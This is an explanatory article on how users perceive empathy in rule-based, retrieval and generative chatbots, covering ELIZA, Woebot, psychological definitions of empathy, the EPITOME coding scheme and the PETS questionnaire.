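# Perceived empathy in scripted and learned chatbots: how users judge it and how to measure it

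## Scripted and learned chatbots, and what perceived empathy is

Perceived empathy is the degree to which a person talking to a chatbot feels understood and cared about, regardless of what happens inside the program. A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that converses in ordinary language, usually by text. Interest in the subject goes back to the 1960s, when people confided in ELIZA, a program that answered typed sentences as a psychotherapist might. It matters in practice today because many people take their troubles to chatbots. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults said they had used AI chatbots for mental health advice, most of them without telling anyone. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots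 for Mental Health Issues*, a study of German psychotherapy patients from October 2026, puts earlier estimates at roughly 25% to 50%, though some of those surveys asked only people who already used such chatbots.

Chatbots differ in how they produce their replies. A rule-based, or scripted, agent follows fixed rules to pick prewritten replies. A learned agent uses a model trained on data to choose or write its replies. A generative agent is a learned agent that composes new text, today usually with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Whether users find one kind more empathetic than another has to be tested, and interpreting the results requires some understanding of how each kind works.

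### How a reply comes about

Suppose a user types, "I've been crying since the interview. I blew it." The message names no emotion, so a listener has to infer the feeling from the crying, connect the crying with the interview, and know that "blew it" means failure and implies some self-blame.

ELIZA replies by using keywords and templates, as Weizenbaum (1966) describes in *ELIZA*. The program scans the message from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has a list of templates. A template splits the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule puts one or more of those parts into a stock phrase, swapping "I" and "you". For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits the pattern "anything, you, anything, me" and becomes "What makes you think I hate you". According to *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024),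 the program starts with the highest-ranked keyword in the message and uses the first of its templates that matches, moving to the next keyword only if none does. When a message contains no keyword, the program prints a noncommittal remark such as "Please go on" or uses something it stored earlier.

ELIZA's reply to the interview message depends on the punctuation. When the program reaches a full stop or comma, it deletes everything before the mark if it has found no keyword yet, and everything after it if it has. Weizenbaum's published script has no entry for "I've" or any other word in the first sentence, so ELIZA deletes that sentence. In "I blew it", the program finds "I", changes it to "you", matches no specific template and uses a catch-all to reply "YOU SAY YOU BLEW IT". If the user had typed "I have" instead of "I've", ELIZA would have kept the part about crying and deleted the part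 about failing. The script does contain a line of sympathy, "I am sorry to hear you are" followed by the user's own word, but only "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick" will trigger it. Readers can try such messages themselves because Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got the original code running again, although this version lacks a few of the functions in the 1966 description.

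A flowchart bot depends less on what the user types. Its designers draw a tree of prewritten messages, and the user's choice among suggested answers determines which message comes next. Woebot, a therapy chatbot, had this form in 2017. It also accepted typed text, but used language processing only at certain points, to pick the route through the tree (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*). A user who reported loneliness read "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely", and then that everyone feels a little lonely sometimes. Our job-seeker would probably be asked about mood, tap "sad", and get a similar line for sadness. The sympathy is explicit and suits the mood, because a person wrote it for that mood. The bot would not respond to the interview itself unless a writer had foreseen interviews and given them a branch.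 The self-attachment coach, another therapy bot discussed later, also follows a script.

Retrieval chatbots also use stored replies, but a learned model chooses among them. In a common design, the model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The program finds the stored message closest to the user's and returns the reply paired with it. The two messages don't have to share any particular word, so the interview message could match "I failed my exam and can't stop crying" and return "That sounds so painful, after all the work you put in." ELIZA cannot match messages by meaning in this way. However, a retrieval chatbot cannot change the wording of a stored reply, so a reply that mentions an exam will still mention it to a user who wrote about an interview.

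*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains that a large language model takes the whole conversation so far, including its own output, produces a likely next token (a word or part of a word), and repeats the step with that token added. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), ChatGPT's predictions draw on both patterns in text and the preferences of human users, so that the result sounds natural and meets the user's needs. The reply might run: "I'm sorry. It sounds as if you really wanted this, and now you keep going over what went wrong. Which part stays with you?" This joins the two sentences and treats "I blew it" as the user's own verdict, not as a fact. But the model cannot tell whether the user did badly or whether the interview was for a job or a visa, and "you really wanted this" is a guess that will seem perceptive if it is right and presumptuous if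 it is wrong. Nobody checked the reply beforehand, and a second run may produce a different one, so a handful of replies may not show how the bot usually responds.

### Hybrids, and the long preference for scripts

"Rule-based" and "learned" are the ends of a range, and many deployed bots fall between them. In *Development and Evaluation of Three Chatbots for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Yao, Mikhelson and colleagues (2023) call one of their bots rule-based although it has language-processing components. They also trained a model to detect severe symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts, so that the system could send those users to human help. The model caught 85% of the severe cases in their test. Wysa, a mental health app that began with rules, now combines generative AI with a fixed framework, and Golden and Aboujaoude class another app, Youper, as a hybrid too.

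The literature uses these labels loosely. A 2026 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, codes Woebot as "retrieval based", while Golden and Aboujaoude list it among rule-based bots and Yao and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms. The underlying software isn't enough to classify a chatbot either, because a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can be set up to carry out ELIZA's rules. When comparing empathy ratings, it is more useful to know which component chose or wrote the words the user read. If a learned classifier only recognises sadness and then triggers a prewritten line, the wording is still scripted.

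Designers of mental health chatbots long relied mostly on scripts. Yao and colleagues, citing reviews from 2019 and 2022, report that over 90% of psychotherapy chatbots were rule-based. They say this is because a bot with a fixed set of replies is unlikely to say anything inappropriate, and an organisation can approve every reply before release. Nobody can check in advance everything a generative model might write. Training data was also scarce because therapy conversations are private. One early generative system, trained partly on Reddit threads about mental health, gave unhealthy advice.

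*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a meta-analysis, credits rule-based designs with keeping the intervention effective, but finds that they limit what the bot can understand and often hinder a therapeutic bond. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, likewise attributes rule-based bots' weakness in personal engagement to a lack of flexibility. Woebot's makers withdrew the app in 2025, and many new tools now use generative models. Unreviewed text remains a concern, however. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a test of five general-purpose models on crisis messages in which harmful replies were rare but did occur. The testers argued that the rare bad reply matters more for safety than the average reply. In the trial of Therabot, a generative therapy bot, clinicians reviewed the messages, which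 took continuous work because generated text, unlike a script, can't be reviewed once in advance.

### The ELIZA effect

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, parodies a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who left most of the talking to the client. Weizenbaum chose the role because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker and helps the speaker "to maintain his sense of being heard and understood". The speaker then also credits the program with background knowledge and insight that it does not have.

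People did this more readily than Weizenbaum expected. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his recollection from 1976 of being "startled to see how quickly and how very deeply people" became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. The tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants is now called the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1995. The original observations are weak evidence about empathy because they are one programmer's anecdotes, with no questionnaire and no second program for comparison. They establish only that a very simple bot can give some people the impression of being understood, not how many people get that impression or how strong it is.

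The effect has persisted as programs have improved. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that ChatGPT encourages it, because the plain meaning of what it writes can mislead users about how it works. When a user felt understood by ELIZA's "YOU SAY YOU BLEW IT", the user had supplied nearly all the understanding. But a language model's reply does reflect the content of the message, so it is much harder to say how much of the user's impression is unwarranted.

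### Feeling, expressing and perceiving

People debating empathetic machines tend to conflate three questions: whether the machine feels anything, whether its text expresses empathy, and whether the user perceives empathy.

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic attempt to assess whether chatbots feel anything. They combined 13 theories and perspectives on consciousness with expert judgments about a system's properties. They found evidence against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but it was not decisive and was far weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA. They urge caution about the exact probabilities. Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin (2023) are more categorical in *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication*, where they hold that conversational systems cannot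 feel empathy but can use language to create the perception of it.

Expressed empathy is a property of the text, so a researcher can code it from a transcript without asking the user. "YOU SAY YOU BLEW IT" repeats the user's words, which can be a sign of attention between people, but it contains no concern, and a coder would score it low. The user might still feel heard, or might take it as an accusation. A coder could give a warm generated reply the highest score, yet a user who thinks that a machine cannot mean it could feel nothing. Barrett-Lennard's model of empathy in phases, which the next section explains, similarly distinguishes what a listener expresses from what the speaker receives.

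Perceived empathy is a rating of how empathic a chatbot seems, given by the user or by an outside reader of the conversation. It can be measured without deciding whether the chatbot is conscious. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) denies that language models possess empathy as psychologists define it, but observes that people do perceive it in their text. A high rating is therefore evidence about the rater and the conversation, not about whether the machine has an inner life.

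### Reading the numbers

Most of the ratings come from agree/disagree items. The user reads a statement such as "The chatbot understood how I felt" and marks a number, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers then average the answers, but the average doesn't show how much users differed. A chatbot that all five users rate 3 has the same average as one rated 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Some studies therefore report the share of users who agree.

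To compare two bots across different scales, researchers divide the difference between the means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter. The result is a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (mean of bot A − mean of bot B) / standard deviation

If bot A averages 3.9 and bot B 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

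The 2017 Woebot trial illustrates the remaining terms, using depression scores rather than empathy ratings. Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 34 students the bot and 36 an electronic book about depression. After two to three weeks, the mean score on a 27-point depression questionnaire was 11.14 in the Woebot group and 13.67 in the book group, a d of 0.44 in Woebot's favour. The book group's mean had a 95% confidence interval of 12.07 to 15.27. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. The width of an interval reflects the uncertainty of testing a sample, which is why small samples give wide intervals. When the interval for a difference between two bots includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

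A computer randomly assigned students to the book or to Woebot. Random assignment makes systematic differences between the groups at the start unlikely, so a later difference can count as an effect of the treatment. Dropout weakens this protection, and 31% of the book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The trial also lacked blinding, which is keeping participants or raters unaware of the condition they are in or judging. Participants could tell whether they had been given a book or a chatbot. Blinding is often possible when comparing two bots, and it is important for empathy ratings because users who know whether a script or a language model wrote a reply may let that knowledge affect their rating.

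## Defining empathy for a machine: phases, components and behaviours

A questionnaire item such as "The chatbot understood how I felt" measures empathy only if empathy means understanding. A researcher who thinks of empathy as sharing a feeling, or as helping, would write a different item and might rank the same two chatbots differently. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, quote the remark that there may be "as many definitions as there are authors in the field". The definitions that matter for chatbots treat empathy as a process with phases, a set of mental components, or a list of behaviours that a reader can find in a text.

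### Barrett-Lennard's cycle

Chatbot designers have borrowed the phase model of empathy from the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who built on the ideas of Carl Rogers. Rogers held that an empathic listener perceives another person's inner world accurately, as if the listener were that person, but never loses the "as if". Barrett-Lennard divided this process into three phases in *The empathy cycle* (1981) and explained them more fully in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993).

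Suppose someone tells a friend, "I've been crying since the interview. I blew it." Empathy can occur only if the friend is paying attention and is open to knowing what the speaker is going through. In Phase 1, resonance, the speaker's experience becomes vivid to the friend. In Phase 2, expression, the friend shows that response, in words or otherwise, deliberately or not. In Phase 3, received empathy, the speaker becomes aware of being understood and may feel relieved or less alone. The speaker then usually says more, which gives the friend hints about whether they understood correctly and starts the cycle again.

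Meaning can be lost at each step, which Barrett-Lennard calls slippage. A therapist may resonate strongly with a client but hesitate to interrupt, not know how to put the understanding into words, or run out of time. The client may also misunderstand a well-chosen reply or miss it entirely. Barrett-Lennard therefore expected measures taken at different phases to agree moderately at best.

The evidence he cites shows even less agreement than that. When outside judges rated therapists' "accurate empathy", which approximates Phase 2, their ratings correlated weakly, and sometimes not at all, with clients' own reports of being understood. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy also correlated weakly with their clients' ratings. Poor questionnaires could produce the same pattern, but Barrett-Lennard thinks this implausible because the questionnaires had proved reliable. It is hard to refute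 his model with correlations, because he treats low ones as support and says he would distrust very high ones. Still, the low correlations don't depend on the model. They come from human therapy, so they don't show how large the gap is for chatbots, but they are a good reason not to treat a score from a transcript as a substitute for the user's rating. Barrett-Lennard also expected received empathy to be most closely linked to any benefit to the client.

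### What a chatbot has in place of resonance

*An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy* (Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of empathy from Barrett-Lennard and concentrates on the expressive phase, aiming for a bot that could "display compassion toward the user". A learned classifier takes the place of a human listener's resonance. It assigns the user's description of their feelings to one of four categories: sadness, anger, anxiety or fear, and happiness. The bot then responds according to the category. The classifier would probably label our job-seeker's message "sadness", which leaves out the interview and the self-blame.

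Barrett-Lennard would not have accepted a chatbot's show of concern as empathy. He describes a listener who merely observes the other person's words and "technically mirrors back their substance", with a manner of concern. He writes that this is not Phase 2 empathy, because no inner response lies behind the reply. Researchers who speak of a chatbot's expressed empathy have thus kept the behaviour from his second phase but dropped the condition that it come from an inner response. In *The Illusion of Empathy?*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that conversational agents "display" empathy rather than express it, because to express something is to get out what was inside.

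A scripted line has a human author, who may have felt real concern for the lonely or disappointed person they imagined. Barrett-Lennard allows that people can respond empathically to someone they know only through writing or film. But he requires openness to a particular person, and the scriptwriter finished work before this user typed anything. A large language model's individual replies have no such author, and the model does not have to identify a feeling in a separate step before it responds.

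Some researchers have built a visible substitute for resonance. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) had a language model write out an "internal" response to the user's situation, covering both thoughts and feelings, and displayed it alongside the chatbot's replies. In their study of 188 people, this display increased perceived empathy by 14.7%. The model generates the extra text just as it generates the reply, so the result is not evidence of resonance, but it does suggest that users give credit for the appearance of a first phase. *PERM* (2026) goes further and turns the whole cycle into a training method. It scores a model's replies, partly on resonance, from the perspectives of the person seeking empathy, the supporter and a bystander, and then trains the model to earn higher combined scores.

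The return leg of the cycle, in which the user responds to the bot, also matters when comparing scripted and generative bots. If the job-seeker answers, "It's not the job, it's what my dad will say," a language model can use the correction in its next reply. A flowchart bot that offers only the buttons "sad", "anxious" and "fine" gives the user no way to make it. A comparison based on single replies would miss this difference. *MATE* (2025) makes the related point that empathy develops through repeated disclosure and response, and that its success depends on how a reply comes across given what the person has disclosed.

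### Compassion as noticing, relating and acting

Alazraki and colleagues' phrase "display compassion" introduces a second concept, compassion, which is concern for another's suffering combined with a wish or an act to relieve it. Communication researchers have their own phase models of compassion. Way and Tracy (2012), in *Conceptualizing Compassion as Recognizing, Relating and (Re)acting*, trace these models to Kanov and colleagues, who in 2004 named three processes: noticing another's suffering, feeling it, and responding to it. Kanov and colleagues count a response as compassionate only if the responder also notices and feels the suffering.

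Miller revised the model in 2007 after interviewing people whose work involves caring for others. In Miller's version, noticing includes picking up details of a person's life so that the response suits them. Miller also replaced feeling with connecting, because the interviewees described trying to understand a client's situation as well as feeling for the client. The third process, responding, means behaving or communicating in ways that others could see as compassionate.

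Way and Tracy based their own version on 192 hours of research in two American hospices. They prefer "recognising" to "noticing" because the hospice workers also interpreted what patients left unsaid. One nurse explained that a patient who complains of pain sometimes wants someone to sit and talk. "Relating" covers feeling and connecting but doesn't require both. The largest change is the brackets in "(re)acting", which show that the act may come before the feeling. A nursing assistant massaged an unresponsive patient's feet to "kill some time" on a slow day, and felt a connection only when his legs relaxed and his breathing slowed. Inaction can also count, as when staff at one hospice put a silk butterfly outside the room of a patient about to die, as a sign to leave the family in peace.

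These revisions matter for chatbots, although none of the three models was about machines. Kanov and colleagues' condition rules out any bot that feels nothing. Way and Tracy put action at the centre and count behaviour as compassionate if the provider, the recipient or anyone else sees it that way, or could. A bot could meet that standard without feeling anything, but so could almost any kindly worded message, so the standard is too loose for ranking two bots. Way and Tracy also relied on the caregivers' accounts and acknowledge that the receivers' view is missing.

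In *Artificial intelligence technologies and compassion in healthcare*, Morrow, Zidaru and colleagues (2023) treat compassion as the work of a system to which people and machines can each contribute, rather than of a single carer. Drawing on a review of 197 articles, they describe six elements of this system: awareness of suffering, understanding it, connecting with it, judging whether to act, responding with the intention of relieving it, and attending to the effect of the response. A program might detect distress, for instance, and a nurse might decide what to do about it. They added the last element themselves because a system needs feedback on whether it has relieved any suffering. Such feedback could also show when the software should leave a conversation, such as one about bad news, to a person.

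Morrow and colleagues argue that this avoids the dispute over artificial feelings, because they see compassion as a system for motivating care and not just an emotion. But the fifth element raises the dispute again, because it requires somebody to intend to relieve suffering. In a health service, the staff who set up and supervise the software can have that intention. With a stand-alone app, only its makers can, and they may never learn how a particular conversation went. The model is therefore better suited to judging a whole service than a bot's replies. Morrow and colleagues did not examine whether particular technologies work.

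### Components

Psychologists more often divide empathy by the mental abilities involved. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) lists three components on which researchers generally agree. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels. Affective, or emotional, empathy is sharing the feeling while knowing it is the other person's. Motivational empathy is an interest in protecting or improving the other person's wellbeing, which makes someone inclined to offer support.

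The components usually occur together, but evidence from clinical populations suggests that cognitive and affective empathy can occur separately, according to *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026). The paper warns against comparing a language model to a person with blunted emotions, arguing that the model has no emotional machinery to blunt. Still, the clinical evidence supports distinguishing what a system produces from what it feels.

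Turning the components of empathy into scores can change their meaning. *EMPA* (2026) evaluates a language model by having it talk with a simulated user over many turns while another program judges the exchange. It treats emotional expression alone as insufficient for empathy, and scores understanding, emotional experience and intentional action. But it defines "affective empathy" as the ability to recognise, validate and help regulate the user's emotions so that the user feels accepted, which leaves out the shared feeling that defined the component in psychology. A high "affective" score may therefore mean only that the chatbot's replies were validating, and readers need to check the scoring rule before comparing the score with any other study. *SENSE-7* (2025) extends the list of components, adding instrumental and exploratory functions to the cognitive and affective ones when it classifies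 behaviours that users perceive as empathic.

### Behaviours that a coder can find

EPITOME, the best-specified of the behavioural schemes discussed here, does not rate inner states. Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed it with clinical psychologists for online forums where untrained people support one another, and describe it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). A coder reads a post and a reply, then scores the reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each of three behaviours. The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

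| Behaviour | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: warmth, compassion or concern | Hints at the emotion: "Everything will be fine" | Names the emotion: "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: an understanding of what the person feels or has experienced | Only mentions understanding: "I understand how you feel" | States the inferred feeling, or describes a similar experience: "This must be terrifying" |
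| Exploration: a question about something the person left unsaid | Generic: "What happened?" | Names the feeling or experience it asks about: "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that offers only advice or facts, such as "Try talking to friends", gets 0 on all three.

Sharma and colleagues trained eight coders by telephone and had them code 10,143 pairs of posts and replies. Agreement between coders averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is somewhat better than the roughly 0.60 that earlier researchers had reached for face-to-face therapy. The replies also provide a human baseline. About 6% contained a strong emotional reaction, 15% a strong exploration and 26% a strong interpretation. Cuadra and colleagues applied this approach to the chatbots of 2024 and found that they could display empathy but did worse than people at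 interpreting and exploring a user's experience.

Because the scheme needs only text, researchers can use it where questioning distressed people would be risky. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 300 volunteer supporters to write replies with or without suggestions from an AI system. Software that scores expressed empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the unassisted ones 1.48. Other forum members also preferred the assisted replies, by 47% to 37%, with the rest tied. For safety reasons, the people who wrote the original posts did not rate the replies.

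Both teams justify measuring only the empathy expressed in the text by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy with good outcomes. That link can hold even though expressed and received empathy correlate weakly, since a reply may help a person in ways unrelated to feeling understood. But it doesn't make the coder's score a measure of what the user perceived, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ. Barrett-Lennard had a deeper doubt about such schemes, because he thought that restating someone's feelings was only one channel for empathy. A metaphor, a simple question or a mother's holding of a distressed child can also convey it, so he concluded that "empathy cannot be formularized on an action level". EPITOME can accommodate questions, but it has no category for metaphors.

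### What users mean by the word

None of these definitions came from the people who fill in the questionnaires. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users and asked what they meant by empathy, first in general and then in an AI. Their answers contained five components:

- **Understanding:** grasping another person's thoughts, situation or emotions accurately and with insight.
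- **Resonating:** having emotions that match the other person's.
- **Caring:** feeling genuine concern.
- **Expressing:** showing empathy through language, tone or behaviour, for example by validating feelings or by not judging.
- **Helping:** doing something meant to improve matters, such as giving practical advice or challenging the person's opinion when appropriate.

Almost all participants regarded AI empathy as a programmed simulation, and most thought it lacked resonating and caring. They still found the understanding, expressing and helping meaningful enough to tell chatbots sensitive things. They credited a chatbot with understanding when it went beyond repeating their words, remembered earlier details or recognised a feeling they had not stated. A bot that mostly echoes the user, as ELIZA does, would fail by these criteria, and a flowchart bot would pass only in situations its writers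 had anticipated.

Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They do show that someone can rate a chatbot "empathetic" without believing that it feels anything. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier research, repeated in 2025, in which laypeople disagreed widely about which items on academic empathy scales described empathy. Two users who see a bot the same way may therefore rate it 2 and 5 because they define empathy differently.

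### One reply under each definition

The generated reply to the job-seeker from the previous section illustrates these differences: "I'm sorry. It sounds as if you really wanted this, and now you keep going over what went wrong. Which part stays with you?" The judgements below apply each definition to the reply as written, and a trained coder might disagree on a point or two.

| Definition | Verdict on the reply |
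|---|---|
| Barrett-Lennard's cycle | Not expressed empathy in his strict sense unless an inner response lies behind it; only the user can report received empathy |
| Cognitive, affective and motivational components | Cognitive: yes, if the guess is right. Affective: no sign of a shared feeling beyond "I'm sorry". Motivational: unclear |
| EPITOME | Emotional reaction 1, interpretation 2, exploration 1: a total of 4 out of 6 |
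| Miller's model | Notices the interview, takes the user's perspective and responds: all three processes, at least in appearance |
| Way and Tracy's model | Compassionate if the user or an onlooker could see it that way |
| Morrow and colleagues' system | Incomplete until someone or something attends to the effect on the user |
| Users interviewed by Cao and colleagues | Understanding and expressing: yes. Resonating and caring: most would say no. Helping: not yet |

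The widest gap is between EPITOME and Barrett-Lennard's cycle, since a coder can award 4 out of 6 without asking what produced the words. EPITOME also does not measure accuracy, which matters to the user. "You really wanted this" earns the full 2 points for interpretation because it states an inferred experience. If the user never wanted the job and is crying because a visa depended on it, the score stays the same but the user feels misread. The empathy expressed then differs from the empathy received, which is more likely with a confident guess than a vague one.

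The definitions also disagree about advice. If the bot had written only, "Email them tomorrow, thank them, and ask for feedback," an EPITOME coder would have to score the reply 0, yet some of Cao and colleagues' participants named practical advice as part of empathy. Others valued a chatbot that listened without rushing to solutions, so users would also disagree with each other about this reply. The difference especially affects scripted therapy bots that spend much of a session giving exercises, because an exercise with no sympathetic wording adds nothing to the EPITOME score, whereas a user may take it as a sign that the bot is trying to help.

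### Whether a display without feeling counts

Many critics consider all such scoring misguided because a machine that feels nothing cannot empathise. Perry's *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) takes this position. In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that genuine empathy requires congruence of feelings, meaning that the empathiser must feel what it is like to have the other's emotion in that situation. If a language model has no feelings, it fails this test however well its replies read. Barrett-Lennard's exclusion of technical mirroring also leads to this conclusion.

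The objection also has an ethical side. Cuadra and colleagues warn that displays of empathy can deceive and exploit people, and found that models of the time displayed similar amounts of empathy to users with harmful ideologies and to the people those ideologies harm. A human listener's sympathy usually depends on how they judge the situation. A display of empathy that doesn't depend on such a judgment is less informative, even to a user who doesn't care whether the machine feels.

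The usual reply leaves open whether machines feel. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, describe empathy in people as resonating with another's emotions, taking their perspective and generating compassionate concern, but for AI they ask how its seemingly empathic expressions make people feel. They think such expressions could improve human welfare, though they acknowledge serious pitfalls. Cuadra and colleagues, who are much more critical of the technology, also leave aside whether machines can feel. Tagesson and Stenseke, in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, respond to Perry by pointing to the listener's doubts. We can doubt whether even another human being sees the world as we do, and that doubt can keep us from believing in someone's empathy whether or not it is there.

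The reply works for measurement, since a rating of perceived empathy is not evidence about the machine's inner life. It doesn't refute Misselhorn, who is defining genuine empathy and could accept every rating as accurate. It also doesn't remove the worry about deception, which depends on what users believe. In Cao and colleagues' interviews, almost all users thought the empathy was simulated and still valued it, which is some evidence against the assumption that perceived empathy always rests on a mistake. Other users may be less clear that the empathy is simulated, and a high rating alone can't show whether a user understands this.

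### Choosing a definition

Schaich Borg and Read argue that it is more useful to ask which capabilities a given use requires than to look for "true" empathy. The same approach works for choosing a measure. To find out whether users find one bot more empathetic than another, researchers need users' reports of feeling understood, because the question concerns the received phase of empathy. Coding transcripts cannot replace those reports. It helps to ask separately about understanding, caring and helping, because users answering a single item on "empathy" can each apply their own definition.

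Someone improving a bot also needs to know what to change, which a user's rating of 2 out of 5 doesn't show. Coding the replies with EPITOME can show, for instance, that a script contains plenty of sympathy but no exploratory questions, which its writers can fix. Coding is also safer when users are in acute distress. Component scores suit tests of a language model's abilities, if the published rule defines "affective". For a hospital deciding how software and staff should share the work, Morrow and colleagues' six elements are more useful than any rating of a single reply, because they cover who checks whether the patient feels better.

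## Asking users: questionnaires for empathy and engagement

The easiest way to learn whether users find a chatbot empathetic is to ask them after the conversation how far they agree with a single statement, such as "The chatbot displayed empathy". This takes a few seconds, so most users will answer. The evaluation of the self-attachment coach included an item of this kind.

The word "displayed" directs attention to the bot's behaviour, so a user can agree and still feel misunderstood. Users can also mean different things by "empathy", as Cao and colleagues' interviews illustrated. "The chatbot understood how I felt" is less ambiguous. But with any single item, there are no other answers to offset a misreading or a careless click.

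In *SENSE-7*, a Microsoft Research study, users rated chatbot replies for empathy overall and on seven narrower dimensions. The seven ratings usually moved together. Their Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, was 0.96. A single overall rating would therefore often have been enough, but it would have hidden the differences in 8.4% of the replies to which all seven dimensions applied, where users rated one dimension poor and another good.

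The overall rating agreed most closely with the rating for recognising the user's feelings. But users most often ranked understanding their perspective and goals as the most important dimension. A single item may therefore reflect how well a bot recognises feelings more than how well it provides what users most want.

### Building a scale for machines

For years, researchers measured the empathy of chatbots and robots by rewording questionnaires about people, often without checking that the new versions worked. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* from scratch because people may not judge a machine's empathy as they judge a person's. They interviewed 18 experts, mostly in human-computer interaction and psychology, and condensed the interviews into 100 statements. Eight other experts rated how relevant each statement was to empathy,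 and the team dropped 55. A focus group removed nine more and added two reworded ones, which left 38.

Next, 324 people recruited online each read and heard a description of one imagined system, then rated it on all 38 statements. The descriptions came in pairs, one of an empathic system and one of a task-oriented system. In the mental health pair, for example, one chatbot talked with the user about emotional problems and the other asked multiple-choice questions.

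The team then used factor analysis to find groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. The analysis found two groups, and the team kept the 12 items most strongly tied to one or the other. Another 200 people watched animated films of four new systems and rated them. The team removed two items that fitted poorly, then confirmed the final ten-item version with ratings from a further 100 people.

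Users answer each item on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with the items in random order. The invented answers below are those of the job-seeker from the earlier sections, who has just used a flowchart bot that gave kind replies about sadness but never addressed the interview.

| Item | Statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The system considered my mental state. | 60 |
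| E2 | The system seemed emotionally intelligent. | 40 |
| E3 | The system expressed emotions. | 30 |
| E4 | The system sympathized with me. | 65 |
| E5 | The system showed interest in me. | 45 |
| E6 | The system supported me in coping with an emotional situation. | 60 |
| U1 | The system understood my goals. | 30 |
| U2 | The system understood my needs. | 35 |
| U3 | I trusted the system. | 75 |
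| U4 | The system understood my intentions. | 40 |

The E items form the subscale Emotional Responsiveness (PETS-ER), and the U items form Understanding and Trust (PETS-UT). Each subscale score is the mean of its items, and the total weights the subscales by their number of items:

PETS-ER = 300 / 6 = 50

PETS-UT = 180 / 4 = 45

PETS = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 48

The total is therefore the average of the ten answers. The published PETS-UT means for the four filmed systems don't fit this formula, which matters when comparing a bot with them. The empathic game robot has a total of 75.5 and a PETS-ER of 76.2, which would require a PETS-UT of about 74.5, but the published figure is 49.7. All four PETS-UT means are about two-thirds of what they should be, as if the sum of four answers had been divided by six.

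### How far to rely on PETS

Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 for both the whole scale and PETS-ER, and 0.87 for PETS-UT. When 51 people repeated the ratings after 12 weeks, the agreement between their old and new scores, where 1 means identical, was 0.94 for the total and 0.80 for PETS-UT. Scores also differed greatly between the empathic systems and the others (d = 2.12).

These figures probably make the scale look better than it is. The films contrasted a talking, blushing robot and a sympathetic voice assistant with a phone app and an office program that sent notifications. Almost any statement about warmth would separate such systems, and statements that all separate them will also correlate. Two chatbots that both write polite English are much more alike, so users' answers may be less consistent and the difference in the chatbots' scores will usually be far smaller.

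The team tested whether PETS measures empathy specifically by having another 96 people fill in several questionnaires about the same films. PETS scores hardly correlated with ease of use (0.10 for PETS-ER and 0.13 for PETS-UT), and PETS-ER correlated at 0.53 with a scale for how well user and system understood each other's feelings. The results for human-likeness were less clear. The correlations were low, at about 0.35 and 0.33, but in a separate test the upper ends of the confidence intervals reached about 0.85, above the team's limit of 0.75. The sample was too small to rule out that PETS scores partly reflect how human a system seems, which would favour a fluent generative bot over a script.

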